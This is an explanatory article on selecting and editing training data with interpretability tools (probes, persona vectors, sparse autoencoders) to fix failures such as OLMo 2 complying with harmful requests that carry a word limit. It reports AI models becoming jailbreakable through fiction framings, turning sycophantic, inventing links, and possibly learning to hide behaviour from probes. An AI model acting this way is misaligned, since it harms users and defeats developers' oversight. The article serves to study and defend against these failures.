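# Using interpretability features to select training data for fixing model failures

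## How a model failure can be fixed through its training data

A model learns its behaviour from training examples. When it does something its developers did not want, one remedy is to find the examples that taught the behaviour, or others that would correct it, then change the data and train again. Finding them is hard because a training set can hold hundreds of thousands of examples, too many for anyone to read. Developers usually search by what they can see, such as the words of a text, the label on an image or the mistakes the model makes. Researchers have also begun to search using the model's internals, the numbers it computes while processing an example. They hope these numbers are a better predictor of what an example will teach the model than its visible properties are.

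OLMo 2 7B, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released with its intermediate training stages, has a failure that suits this kind of fix. It refuses to "write a message spreading false information about a competitor", but usually writes the message when the request includes "(no more than 50 words)". Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, traced this failure to one stage of training. Before that stage, the model refused in all 100 responses sampled for each version of the request. Afterward, it still refused the bare request every time but complied with the word-limited one 95% of the time. Harmful compliance also rose sharply on 120 prompts from a collection of real conversations, each combining a harmful request with an instruction about length, tone or format. It rose even more in the 32-billion-parameter version of the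 model.

Ai2's own safety tests showed little sign of the problem. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper that accompanied the release, reports that the 7B model's average safety score fell only from 94.6 to 93.7 over the same stage.

### What SFT and DPO do with an example

Ai2 first trained OLMo 2 on a very large body of text and then turned it into an assistant in several stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). An SFT example is a prompt with one response worth imitating. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of that response. This makes the model slightly more likely to do whatever the response does.

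Direct preference optimization (DPO) came next, and this is the stage that introduced the failure. A DPO example is a prompt $x$ with two responses, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave the loss that training tries to make small, which for a single pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

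Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of a response under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model. The score $s(y)$ therefore measures how much more likely training has made the response $y$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the reference. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

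DPO therefore teaches the model the difference between two responses. If the preferred responses in a dataset differ from the rejected ones in a way nobody intended, the model learns that difference too. For OLMo 2, Ai2 drew responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o rate them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. Ai2 used the response with the highest average rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. GPT-4o did not rate harmlessness, so a response that met a harmful request in exactly the required format could plausibly score higher than a polite refusal. Goodfire found such pairs, including one in which the preferred response writes a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the rejected response declines to. The dataset also contains pairs in which the refusal is the preferred response.

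Preference training has had similar side effects elsewhere. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues found in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) that training on Dolci, a common open preference dataset, left a model easier to jailbreak (trick into unsafe answers) than it was after SFT. OLMo 3 7B, a later Ai2 model, sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO as before, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

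### Activations, directions, probes and autoencoders

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. For text, each layer computes one list per token, and researchers often average these lists over the tokens of a response to get a single list for the whole response. A list of $d$ activations is a point in $d$-dimensional space.

A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as refusal, flattery or stripes. Researchers usually represent it as a direction in that space, a vector $\mathbf{v}$. The projection of an input's activations $\mathbf{a}(x)$ onto the direction measures how strongly the input expresses the concept:

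$$\langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{a}(x) \rangle = v_1 a_1 + v_2 a_2 + \dots + v_d a_d$$

In a toy network with two activations and a direction $\mathbf{v} = (0.8, 0.6)$, an input with activations $(3, 1)$ has a projection of 3.0, and an input with activations $(1, -2)$ has a projection of −0.4. The first input expresses the concept, while the second, if anything, expresses its opposite. Cosine similarity is a related measure that divides the projection by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them.

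If the concept is known in advance, a researcher can gather inputs that have it and inputs that lack it, and compute $\mathbf{v}$ as the difference between the two groups' average activations. Another way is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that computes $\sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{a} + b)$ as the probability that the concept is present, and use its learned weights $\mathbf{w}$ as $\mathbf{v}$. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes this for images, with photographs of striped objects in one group and random photographs in the other. A probe that works shows that the activations carry the information, but the model may not use it.

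Often, though, nobody knows which concept to look for, and then a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a few active features out of many thousands and then rebuilds the original numbers from them. Its encoder computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

where the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of offsets and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations as $\hat{\mathbf{a}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, so each active feature contributes one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and that column is the feature's direction. Training punishes both a poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once. For the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, He, Wang and colleagues (2026),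 in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, aiming for 80 or 160 active at a time. (They used a variant of ReLU with a learned threshold for each feature.)

The features have no names at first, so a person or another language model has to look at the inputs that activate a feature most and work out what they share. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts, but concede that simpler tools often do better on known ones. They review one evaluation of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which classifiers trained on SAE features did not beat classifiers trained directly on the activations. This is roughly what one would expect, since the SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the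 activations.

### From the failure to a retrained model

With these tools the repair of OLMo 2 goes through five steps.

1. Describe the failure. Goodfire collected 150 prompts on which the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied. For each prompt they subtracted the activations of the refusal from those of the compliant response, then averaged the differences into one direction. They call this direction a probe, although they trained no classifier to get it.
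2. Score the data. For each DPO pair they subtracted the activations of the rejected response from those of the preferred one and took the cosine similarity with the direction from step 1. A high score marks a pair that pushes the model the way the failure went.
3. Edit the data. They removed up to 30,000 of the highest-scoring pairs from a set of about 378,000. In other runs they kept those pairs and swapped the two labels.
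4. Retrain. They went back to the SFT model and ran DPO again on the edited set.
5. Check. They measured harmful responses on the 120 prompts from real conversations, which had played no part in building the direction, and tested mathematics, instruction-following and needless refusal for damage.

Removing the 30,000 pairs cut harmful responses by 63%. Steps 4 and 5 take the most resources, but they can't be skipped because a score is only a prediction of what training will do. Interpreting a drop in the failure rate also requires comparing the new model with one retrained on the full data and one retrained after deleting the same number of pairs at random.

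### Three ways to score an example

The score in step 2 can use different kinds of evidence. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that trace a model's output to parts of the input, to training examples, and to components inside the network. Research groups have mostly developed these methods separately and use conflicting terms. For instance, "feature attribution" normally refers to pixels or words, not to directions in the activations, so "input attribution" is the clearer name.

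The most direct approach is to score training examples by feature activation. This involves running each example through the model, projecting its activations onto the feature's direction, and sorting the examples by the result. A refinement called the projection difference subtracts the projection of the model's own response to the same prompt, because an example can express a concept strongly and still teach the model nothing if it would have answered that way anyway. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the projection difference as a way to catch examples that text-based filters miss and that are likely to shift a model's personality.

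Input attribution identifies which parts of one input drove the output. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used it on an image classifier that recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. Their heat maps, which colour each pixel by its contribution, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the photo's source. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's output from car to horse. Such maps help with choosing data when the failure is tied to a particular part of the input, because one can look for training images whose heat falls on the tag. They help less with a failure like "complies when given a word limit", which has no obvious place in a text. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Concept Influence* that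 heat maps show where a model attends but often fail to explain what that region represents to the model.

The third kind of score, influence, describes how the model's behaviour would change if a training example had counted slightly more or had been absent. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model without each example in turn, which would take too much computation. An influence function instead estimates the change from gradients, the sensitivities of the model's outputs and losses to its weights. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that when the target is the loss on a test example, a positive value means that extra weight on the training example would make that prediction worse. The target can also be the activation of a feature, a version that Kowal and colleagues call Concept Influence. In this version, the feature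 defines the failure and the gradients estimate which data push the model towards it.

Influence functions come from robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017) applied them to modern neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Concept directions from linear classifiers followed in a paper posted in late 2017 and published in 2018. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied SAEs to a language model's activations. Selecting training data with language-model features became practical only in 2025 and 2026, first with the persona-vector work that introduced the projection difference, then with the studies by Goodfire and by Kowal and colleagues.

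### Removing examples or adding them

Once the training examples have been scored, the simplest edit is to filter out the harmful ones before training. This helps only if the data taught the model the wrong behaviour. If the model fails because it has seen too few examples of the right behaviour, there may be nothing to remove, and developers can instead add corrective examples, either from another dataset or written for the purpose. Swapping the labels of a preference pair removes a harmful example and adds a corrective one.

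Removing training data can make a model worse. Ai2 tried dropping the multilingual examples from OLMo 2's SFT data, because the model was not meant to be multilingual, and average performance fell by about half a point. Adding data may not fix a failure either. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Kaczér and colleagues that tried several countermeasures, including mixing in automatically selected safe data. None fully prevented the broad misbehaviour while preserving what the model learned from the narrow examples.

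### Selecting by visible behaviour

A cheaper and much older alternative to all of this is behavioural data mining, which selects examples by what anyone can observe in texts, images, labels or outputs. It may involve a keyword search, a language model that grades each response for toxicity, a ready-made harm classifier such as WildGuard, or a collection of the cases a model gets wrong. Ai2 used no interpretability when it removed instructions that mentioned a date cutoff from the training data for some of the later OLMo 2 models. The team had noticed that these instructions tended to accompany invented cutoff dates and answers opening "As an AI language model...".

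Behavioural mining needs no access to a model's weights, its criterion is written in plain words that a colleague can dispute, and the same labels can be used for any number of models. Keyword rules cost almost nothing to run. Language-model judges cost more on large datasets. Goodfire spent $500 to have GPT-5-mini score the OLMo 2 pairs, which was more than it cost to run their probe on them. But a judge is quick to set up, and a fair comparison has to give it a sensible instruction and have it remove the same number of examples as the other method.

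### Two open questions

Selecting data using a model's internals is better than behavioural mining only if it leads to a lower failure rate after retraining, for the same amount of data changed and with no more damage to other abilities. The choice of examples can matter. Paulo and colleagues trained a model only on wrong career advice, so every example was harmful, and about 45% of its answers to their test questions were misaligned. Removing one fifth of the data lowered that to about 40% or raised it to almost 55%, depending on which fifth they removed. Whether finding the right fifth to remove requires examining the model's internals is a separate question.

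It is also unclear whether repeated selection teaches models to hide unwanted behaviour from probes. Suppose a developer filters data with a probe, retrains the model, and finds that the probe no longer responds. The behaviour may be gone, or it may persist in a form the probe can no longer detect. Researchers disagree about how much this risk should restrain them. Neel Nanda, in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, thinks it would be a mistake not to do the research needed to find out. A commenter on the post objects to selling such methods to frontier AI companies, arguing that interpretability tools should remain a held-out test of whether a model is safe.

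## Finding the feature that corresponds to a failure

Before developers can search a training set for the cause of a failure, they need a direction in the model's activations that represents the failure. If they already know what goes wrong, they can collect examples of it and compute the direction from those. If they have a new dataset and don't know what it will teach, they have to start with a large set of features and look for the ones that the data would reinforce.

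### Building a direction for a known failure

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated recipe for character traits. A developer supplies the name of a trait, such as sycophancy, and a short definition. The pipeline writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, and the model answers them. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of answers:

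$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}(y_j^{+}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}(y_j^{-})$$

Here $y_j^{+}$ is an answer that shows the trait and $y_j^{-}$ is one that does not. Subtracting cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as their topics, but leaves any other differences between them. If the sycophantic answers are also longer, for example, the vector will partly measure length. Anthropic focused on three traits, evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

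Bhalla and colleagues used a variant in which a different language model writes both answers and the model under study only reads them. This works even for a trait the model never shows by itself. One trait they used was a habit of inserting the word "goblin" into explanations.

OLMo 2's tendency to comply with harmful requests that carry a formatting instruction is harder to describe as a trait, so Goodfire compared the model's checkpoints from before and after DPO instead. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests in 20 categories, and Goodfire added one to three formatting instructions to each. Both checkpoints answered every request 100 times with the instructions and 100 times without, and GPT-5-mini rated the answers for toxicity. Goodfire kept only the 150 requests for which the DPO model gave toxic answers to the version with instructions and the other three combinations of checkpoint and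 version scored zero.

To compute the direction from these 150 requests, they ran both checkpoints' answers through the SFT model. Using the same model for both means the difference comes from the texts, not from changes in the weights.

### How many examples a probe needs

Goodfire could trigger the failure at will, but a rare failure may leave only a few transcripts to learn from. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained some probes to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B and others to recognise dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each probe on between 1 and 150 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or a much larger fixed number (1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers).

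With 1 to 10 positives, the larger set of negatives improved the AUC by about 0.05 on average. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. With 50 to 150 positives, the improvement almost vanished. A larger set of negatives is easy to get in data selection, because a training set contains many ordinary examples that can serve as negatives.

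Synthetic positives helped too, up to a point. When GPT-4o-mini wrote one new spam email for each real one, the probes improved about as much as they would have with twice as many real emails. Ten or twenty synthetic emails for each real one made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

So a handful of examples can be enough for a useful probe, but these conditions were favourable. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and the averages cover only the five kinds of probe that did best. Extra negatives also gave no clear benefit when probes trained on emails were tested on text messages. With 1 to 10 positives, adding them raised the AUC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by about three percentage points. Training examples often differ from the transcripts that revealed a failure at least as much as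 text messages differ from emails, so I expect a probe built from five transcripts to need more checking than one built from 150.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Comparing checkpoints can also reveal failures nobody was looking for. Goodfire took random user prompts, computed how OLMo 2's answers had changed during DPO, and grouped the prompts with the training pairs that pointed in similar directions. Some groups contained harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. Others showed changes in formatting or wordier greetings. Goodfire does not claim that it would have found the failure with formatting instructions from the groups alone. The method also requires a finished training run.

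Researchers have used SAEs to look for problems before training. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* treats each feature as a tag for some property of a text and compares datasets by counting tags. In one comparison of two models' responses, this method used 700,000 tokens of language-model processing, while having a language model compare the responses directly used 3.3 million. The tags need checking against the texts. For example, when the researchers rewrote responses in an "organized" tone, one of the three features that increased most was labeled as relating to the Qt software framework and other technology terms beginning with Q.

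Bhalla and colleagues built this idea into a pipeline for preference data and applied it to Dolci, which has about 260,000 pairs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data, trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the resulting model, and ran both responses of each pair through it. The features therefore correspond to concepts the model already represents when DPO begins. The feature-centred version of the pipeline has five steps.

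1. Group the features. A single feature is often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they put features that tend to fire on the same texts into clusters. This gave 814 feature clusters.
2. Group the pairs. For each pair they added together the activity of every feature cluster in the preferred and rejected responses, then sorted the pairs into 512 data clusters with similar profiles. A data cluster thus holds pairs about similar things, whichever response was the preferred one. Had they grouped pairs by the difference between the responses, the test in step 4 would only have rediscovered how they formed the groups.
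3. Measure the preference. A feature scores +1 for a pair if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred response but not in the rejected one. It scores −1 in the opposite case and 0 otherwise. The average over all features in cluster $m$ is $u_{i,m}$, the score of pair $i$.
4. Compare each data cluster with the rest of the dataset. For data cluster $B_k$ and feature cluster $m$, the difference is

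$$\Delta_{k,m} = \frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{i \in B_k} u_{i,m} \;-\; \frac{1}{N-|B_k|}\sum_{i \notin B_k} u_{i,m}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs in the analysis.

5. Discard unstable results. They computed $\Delta_{k,m}$ separately on two halves of the data, dropped combinations whose sign changed, and by default ranked the others by the smaller of the two values.

Suppose a cluster of ten features represents refusal. If, for a given pair, six of them fire only in the preferred response and one fires only in the rejected response, the pair scores 0.5. If these scores average 0.30 among pairs about weapons and 0.05 among all other pairs, $\Delta$ is 0.25, and the dataset rewards refusal more strongly for weapons than elsewhere. The average over other pairs is subtracted because preferred responses may be longer, which would make many features look rewarded in every data cluster.

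The 512 data clusters and 814 feature clusters form over 400,000 combinations, so some large differences will arise by chance. Requiring the same sign in both halves is a weak safeguard, since half of all combinations that are pure noise would pass. Ranking by the smaller of the two halves' values does more to push those combinations down the list.

A second version starts from clusters of features in the prompts. It takes the preference pairs whose prompts express a cluster most strongly and tests whether their preferred and rejected responses differ unusually. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice, a difference that an average over all prompts would hide.

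### What the predictions got right

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO on the model and sampled its responses to Dolci prompts before and after. They compared the predicted change in each feature cluster with the actual change. The feature-centred predictions reached an $R^2$ of 0.9, meaning they accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes. The prompt-centred predictions reached 0.58, which is unsurprising because the clusters in that version often cover only about 0.1% of the data and may be too small to change the model noticeably.

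An $R^2$ of 0.9 is high, but the same SAE produced the prediction and measured the outcome, so a change it has no feature for would not lower the score. The test prompts also came from the dataset itself. The score therefore doesn't mean that the pipeline predicts 90% of what goes wrong. Neither figure shows how well a simpler method would have done, such as asking a language model to read a sample of pairs and guess.

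The individual findings are easier to judge because Bhalla and colleagues could look for each behaviour in the trained model. The feature-centred version found the pairs that weaken refusals. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the same research, explains that many of them use fiction to excuse a harmful request. In one, the prompt sets up a world without ethics and asks a "rogue AI" to find a dealer, and the preferred response plays along. After DPO, the model also played along when a user asked, supposedly for a thriller, how a character had illegally converted a handgun to fire automatically, a request it had refused before DPO.

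The prompt-centred version found narrower problems. After DPO, the model offered more links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics, and almost all the links the researchers inspected were invented. It also began to praise users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics. Scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed for this model, unlike the OLMo 3 7B result mentioned earlier, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the change. The oddest finding was a group of pairs that reward fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Ai2 (2026), which made Dolci, acknowledged in its account of the work that researchers knew to test for weakened refusals but not for the fish stories.

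I find these cases better evidence for the method than the $R^2$, since each began with a pattern in the data and ended with a behaviour that anyone can check. They don't show how many bad patterns the pipeline missed. Planting a known problem could help to test this, and Goodfire presents its goblin experiment as such a test. The team altered about 5% of the training data to mention goblins, after which the model brought them up in about half of its responses, and the team reports finding and removing the problem. But according to the fuller description by Bhalla and colleagues, the team knew the trait in advance and built its direction from examples written for the purpose. The experiment therefore tests whether the team could suppress a known trait, and is much weaker evidence that the pipeline would have discovered an unknown one.

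### Checking that the direction is the right one

A direction that separates examples of a failure from other examples can reflect some other difference between them. The usual first check is steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations as it generates text. If the direction represents the failure, adding it should make the model show the failure. Anthropic tried this on two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with the "evil" vector produced talk of unethical acts, the sycophancy vector produced flattery, and the hallucination vector produced made-up information.

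Steering can expose problems that a classification test misses. Bhalla and colleagues tested their trait directions on 200 new prompts, both as detectors and by steering. A language model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: showing the trait, following the instruction and fluency. The directions for overconfidence and conflict avoidance both detected their traits with an AUC of 0.99, but the combined steering score was 1.58 for overconfidence and only 0.20 for conflict avoidance. The conflict-avoidance direction may track something that accompanies the trait without producing it, or the researchers may have steered at an unsuitable layer.

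The check is more informative when it includes prompts on which the direction should have no effect. When Goodfire steered OLMo 2's SFT model with their direction, the model complied with far more of the harmful requests that carried a formatting instruction but hardly any more of those that didn't, which closely matches the failure. Goodfire also used steering to choose which layer to take the direction from, using the same 120 prompts on which they later judged the retrained models. This makes those prompts a slightly less independent test than a fresh set would have been. The retrained models showed similar trends with new and more varied formatting instructions, though Goodfire tested these on only ten prompts.

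Another easy test is to read the examples at both ends of the ranking. At the top of Goodfire's ranking, the preferred responses comply with crude or sexual requests and the rejected ones refuse. At the bottom, the preferred responses refuse, but one of the requests is for a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, which would do little harm. The direction seems to partly track compliance in general, so removing the highest-scoring pairs could also remove examples of the model being legitimately helpful. Developers would need to test the retrained model for needless refusals, as Goodfire did.

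Correlated concepts are the hardest problem, because a direction can pass a steering test and still represent more than the intended concept. Bhalla and colleagues built detectors for five kinds of formatting, including bold text, emojis and tables, and used them to change what the model learned. When they targeted one kind with a linear probe, the model also used less of the others, as if the probe had learned "heavily formatted" rather than "bold". Individual SAE features were more specific but reduced the targeted formatting less, possibly because the SAE had split bold text into several features for different contexts and the researchers had found only some of them.

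One way to find such overlaps before retraining is to collect examples that contain only one of the concepts, such as bold text without emojis and emojis without bold text, and check which ones activate the direction.

### Whether another SAE would find the same features

Another weakness of SAEs is that the features they learn can depend on the random seed used to start training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed and matched up their features. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. Only 30% of features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features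 in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so they were not just noise. A real concept may have no feature of its own in the SAE a developer is using.

The reproducibility of an SAE's features also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one common type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. At 50 million tokens, the SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are reproducible. The paper recommends checking reproducibility directly whenever a conclusion depends on individual features.

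Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and found that a feature from one reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. However, GPT-2 is a small model, and they compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable ones tended to respond to word fragments, punctuation or capital letters, and deleting them did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many of them as of the stable ones.

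The unstable features were also less random than they looked. Together, those from one seed spanned much the same region of activation space as those from another, but the SAEs divided that region into features differently.

For data selection, this favours groups of features over single ones, such as the clusters Bhalla and colleagues used. Their split-half check does not test whether findings depend on the SAE's seed, because both halves went through the same SAE. Repeating the analysis with an SAE trained from a second seed would show which ones do. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable SAE by pooling features from several runs and keeping those that reappeared most often, with no apparent loss in reconstruction.

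Finding no problems in a dataset with an SAE is weak evidence that the dataset is safe, since an SAE trained with another seed might have had a feature that revealed one. A positive finding depends less on the seed. Once a developer has used an SAE to find, say, flattery of nonsense physics, they can read the pairs, write contrasting examples and compute a direction from them with the persona-vector method. That direction depends on the examples and the model, and no longer on the SAE's seed.

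## Scoring training examples by how strongly they activate a feature

Once a developer has a direction for the failure, they can use it to score training examples in two main ways, which can rank the same examples in opposite orders.

### Projection and projection difference

Let $\mathbf{a}(x, y)$ be the model's average activations over the tokens of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The simpler score is the projection of the training response onto the feature's direction:

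$$s_{\text{proj}}(x, y) = \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a}(x, y)$$

The projection difference also uses $y'$, the response that the model itself gives to the prompt before training:

$$s_{\text{diff}}(x, y) = \mathbf{v} \cdot [\,\mathbf{a}(x, y) - \mathbf{a}(x, y')\,]$$

Here is an invented example with two activations and the direction $\mathbf{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$.

| Example | Training response | Model's own response | Projection | Projection difference |
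|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| B | (3, 2) | (3, 1.9) | 3.4 | 0.08 |

For A, the training response projects to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 and the model's own response to 1.3, a difference of 0.7. For B, the projections are 3.4 and 3.32, a difference of 0.08. Ranking by projection difference instead of projection therefore moves A ahead of B.

Suppose the direction represents flattery. A could be a request for feedback on a business plan, where the training response gives more praise than the model would. B could be a request for a birthday toast, where the training response is full of praise but about as flattering as the toast the model would have written. Training on A changes how much the model flatters, but training on B hardly does, so the projection difference should better predict what training will change. Kowal and colleagues give the same reason for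 subtracting the model's own response, and they also derive both scores as rough approximations to influence.

The subtraction requires the model to write a response to every prompt in the dataset. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using the activations at the last token of the prompt in place of $\mathbf{a}(x, y')$. Across seven datasets, each with compliant and refusing responses, they found a correlation above 0.9 between the average score and GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the responses were. So the score tracks compliance that is visible in the text. This test doesn't show whether the shortcut ranks individual examples as the full projection difference would.

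The projection difference isn't always the better score. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on all the English data raised the model's score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Plain projection gave the best result, with the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8 after training on only the 5% of the data it ranked safest. One possible reason is that a base model has not yet learned to act as an assistant, so its own responses are a poor baseline. *Where do LLM values come from*, a study of how training data shifts the values that models express, warns that these responses may not be relevant when SFT starts from a base model. The differences in evil scores are also small, so this is weak evidence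 against subtracting the baseline.

### Scoring preference pairs

Goodfire's score for a preference pair, the cosine similarity between the probe and the difference in activations between the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, can be written as

$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{d} = \mathbf{a}(x, y_w) - \mathbf{a}(x, y_l)$$

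If the model's own responses in the invented example were the rejected responses of two preference pairs, A would have a cosine score of 0.99 and B a score of 0.80. The scores are close even though A's projection difference is almost nine times B's, because cosine similarity ignores the size of $\mathbf{d}$ and B's small difference happens to point roughly the right way. A developer using cosine similarity should check for high-scoring pairs whose two responses are nearly identical.

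The pair score also doesn't account for what the model itself would have written. *Where do LLM values come from* describes a case where this led to a wrong prediction. In HH-Harmless, a preference dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the preferred responses are safer than the rejected ones, so the score predicted that training would make OLMo 3's SFT model safer, but the model became less safe. The paper's explanation is that even the preferred responses were much less safe than what the model already wrote. Also projecting the preferred response minus the model's own response would flag such pairs.

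### Predicting changes in character

Anthropic tested the projection difference with its persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, on the same two open models it had steered. The researchers generated various datasets that induce these traits, some indirectly. One contained only math problems with wrong answers, yet training on it made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make up facts. For each dataset, they compared the average projection difference, computed before training, with how strongly the model showed the trait afterwards. The two rose together, so the projection difference predicted well which datasets would induce which traits.

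They then scored individual examples in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models. They trained on the examples with the highest projection differences, on those with the lowest, and on a random sample. The high-scoring examples made the trait stronger than the random sample did, and the low-scoring ones usually made it weaker. This also held after a language model removed examples that openly showed the trait. Some high-scoring examples looked harmless. For instance, requests for romantic roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to underspecified questions promoted hallucination.

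DataShield reports an even larger separation for compliance with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues computed a direction from 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmful response and a refusal, and used it to score Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. Before training on Alpaca examples, Llama 3 8B gave harmful responses to 13% of a set of directly harmful requests. Training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples raised this to 37%. Training instead on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples raised it to 64%, and training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples reduced it to 1.5%.

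Both experiments compare examples from the top and bottom of a ranking, where a score is most likely to work. They don't show that the score can order the examples in the middle, which matters if a developer wants to remove more than a small fraction of the data.

Predicting a change in a model's values from a dataset's average score has been harder. *Where do LLM values come from* ranks 265 values, such as "goal orientation" and "trauma responsiveness", by how strongly a model favours them, and uses several kinds of training-data score to predict how training will change the ranking. Activation differences gave the most consistent positive correlations across models and datasets, although comparing the texts with an ordinary embedding model worked better for SFT. Scoring only 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions. But many of the values correlate with the model's general tendency to refuse,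 so much of the success may come from predicting that tendency. The paper calls its overall results somewhat inconclusive.

A positive average for one dataset is also hard to interpret by itself, because the direction may contain a generic component, such as "sounds like an assistant", that almost any dataset would activate. Anthropic's comparison avoids this problem by comparing datasets along the same direction, but predicting the size of a trait shift for a new dataset then requires having trained the same model on other datasets. A related method, *From Data to Behavior* (2026), also makes predictions for a whole dataset and leaves identifying individual bad examples to future research.

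### Selecting data that activates a wanted feature

Researchers can also use the same scores to choose which examples to keep. *From Insight to Action* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called Interpretability-Guided Data Selection (IGDS) to improve model performance in mathematics, summarisation and translation. The method has four steps.

1. Find candidate features. They run an instruction-tuned model on examples of the task and keep SAE features that are active in most of them, for example 80%, at a chosen token such as the last one of the prompt. Fewer than 10 in every 10,000 features pass.
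2. Test the candidates by intervention. For each feature they add its current contribution to the activations a second time, which doubles it, and measure how much the model's performance improves on a small validation set. By default they keep only the feature with the largest improvement.
3. Score the training data. Each example's score is the activation of that feature at the same token.
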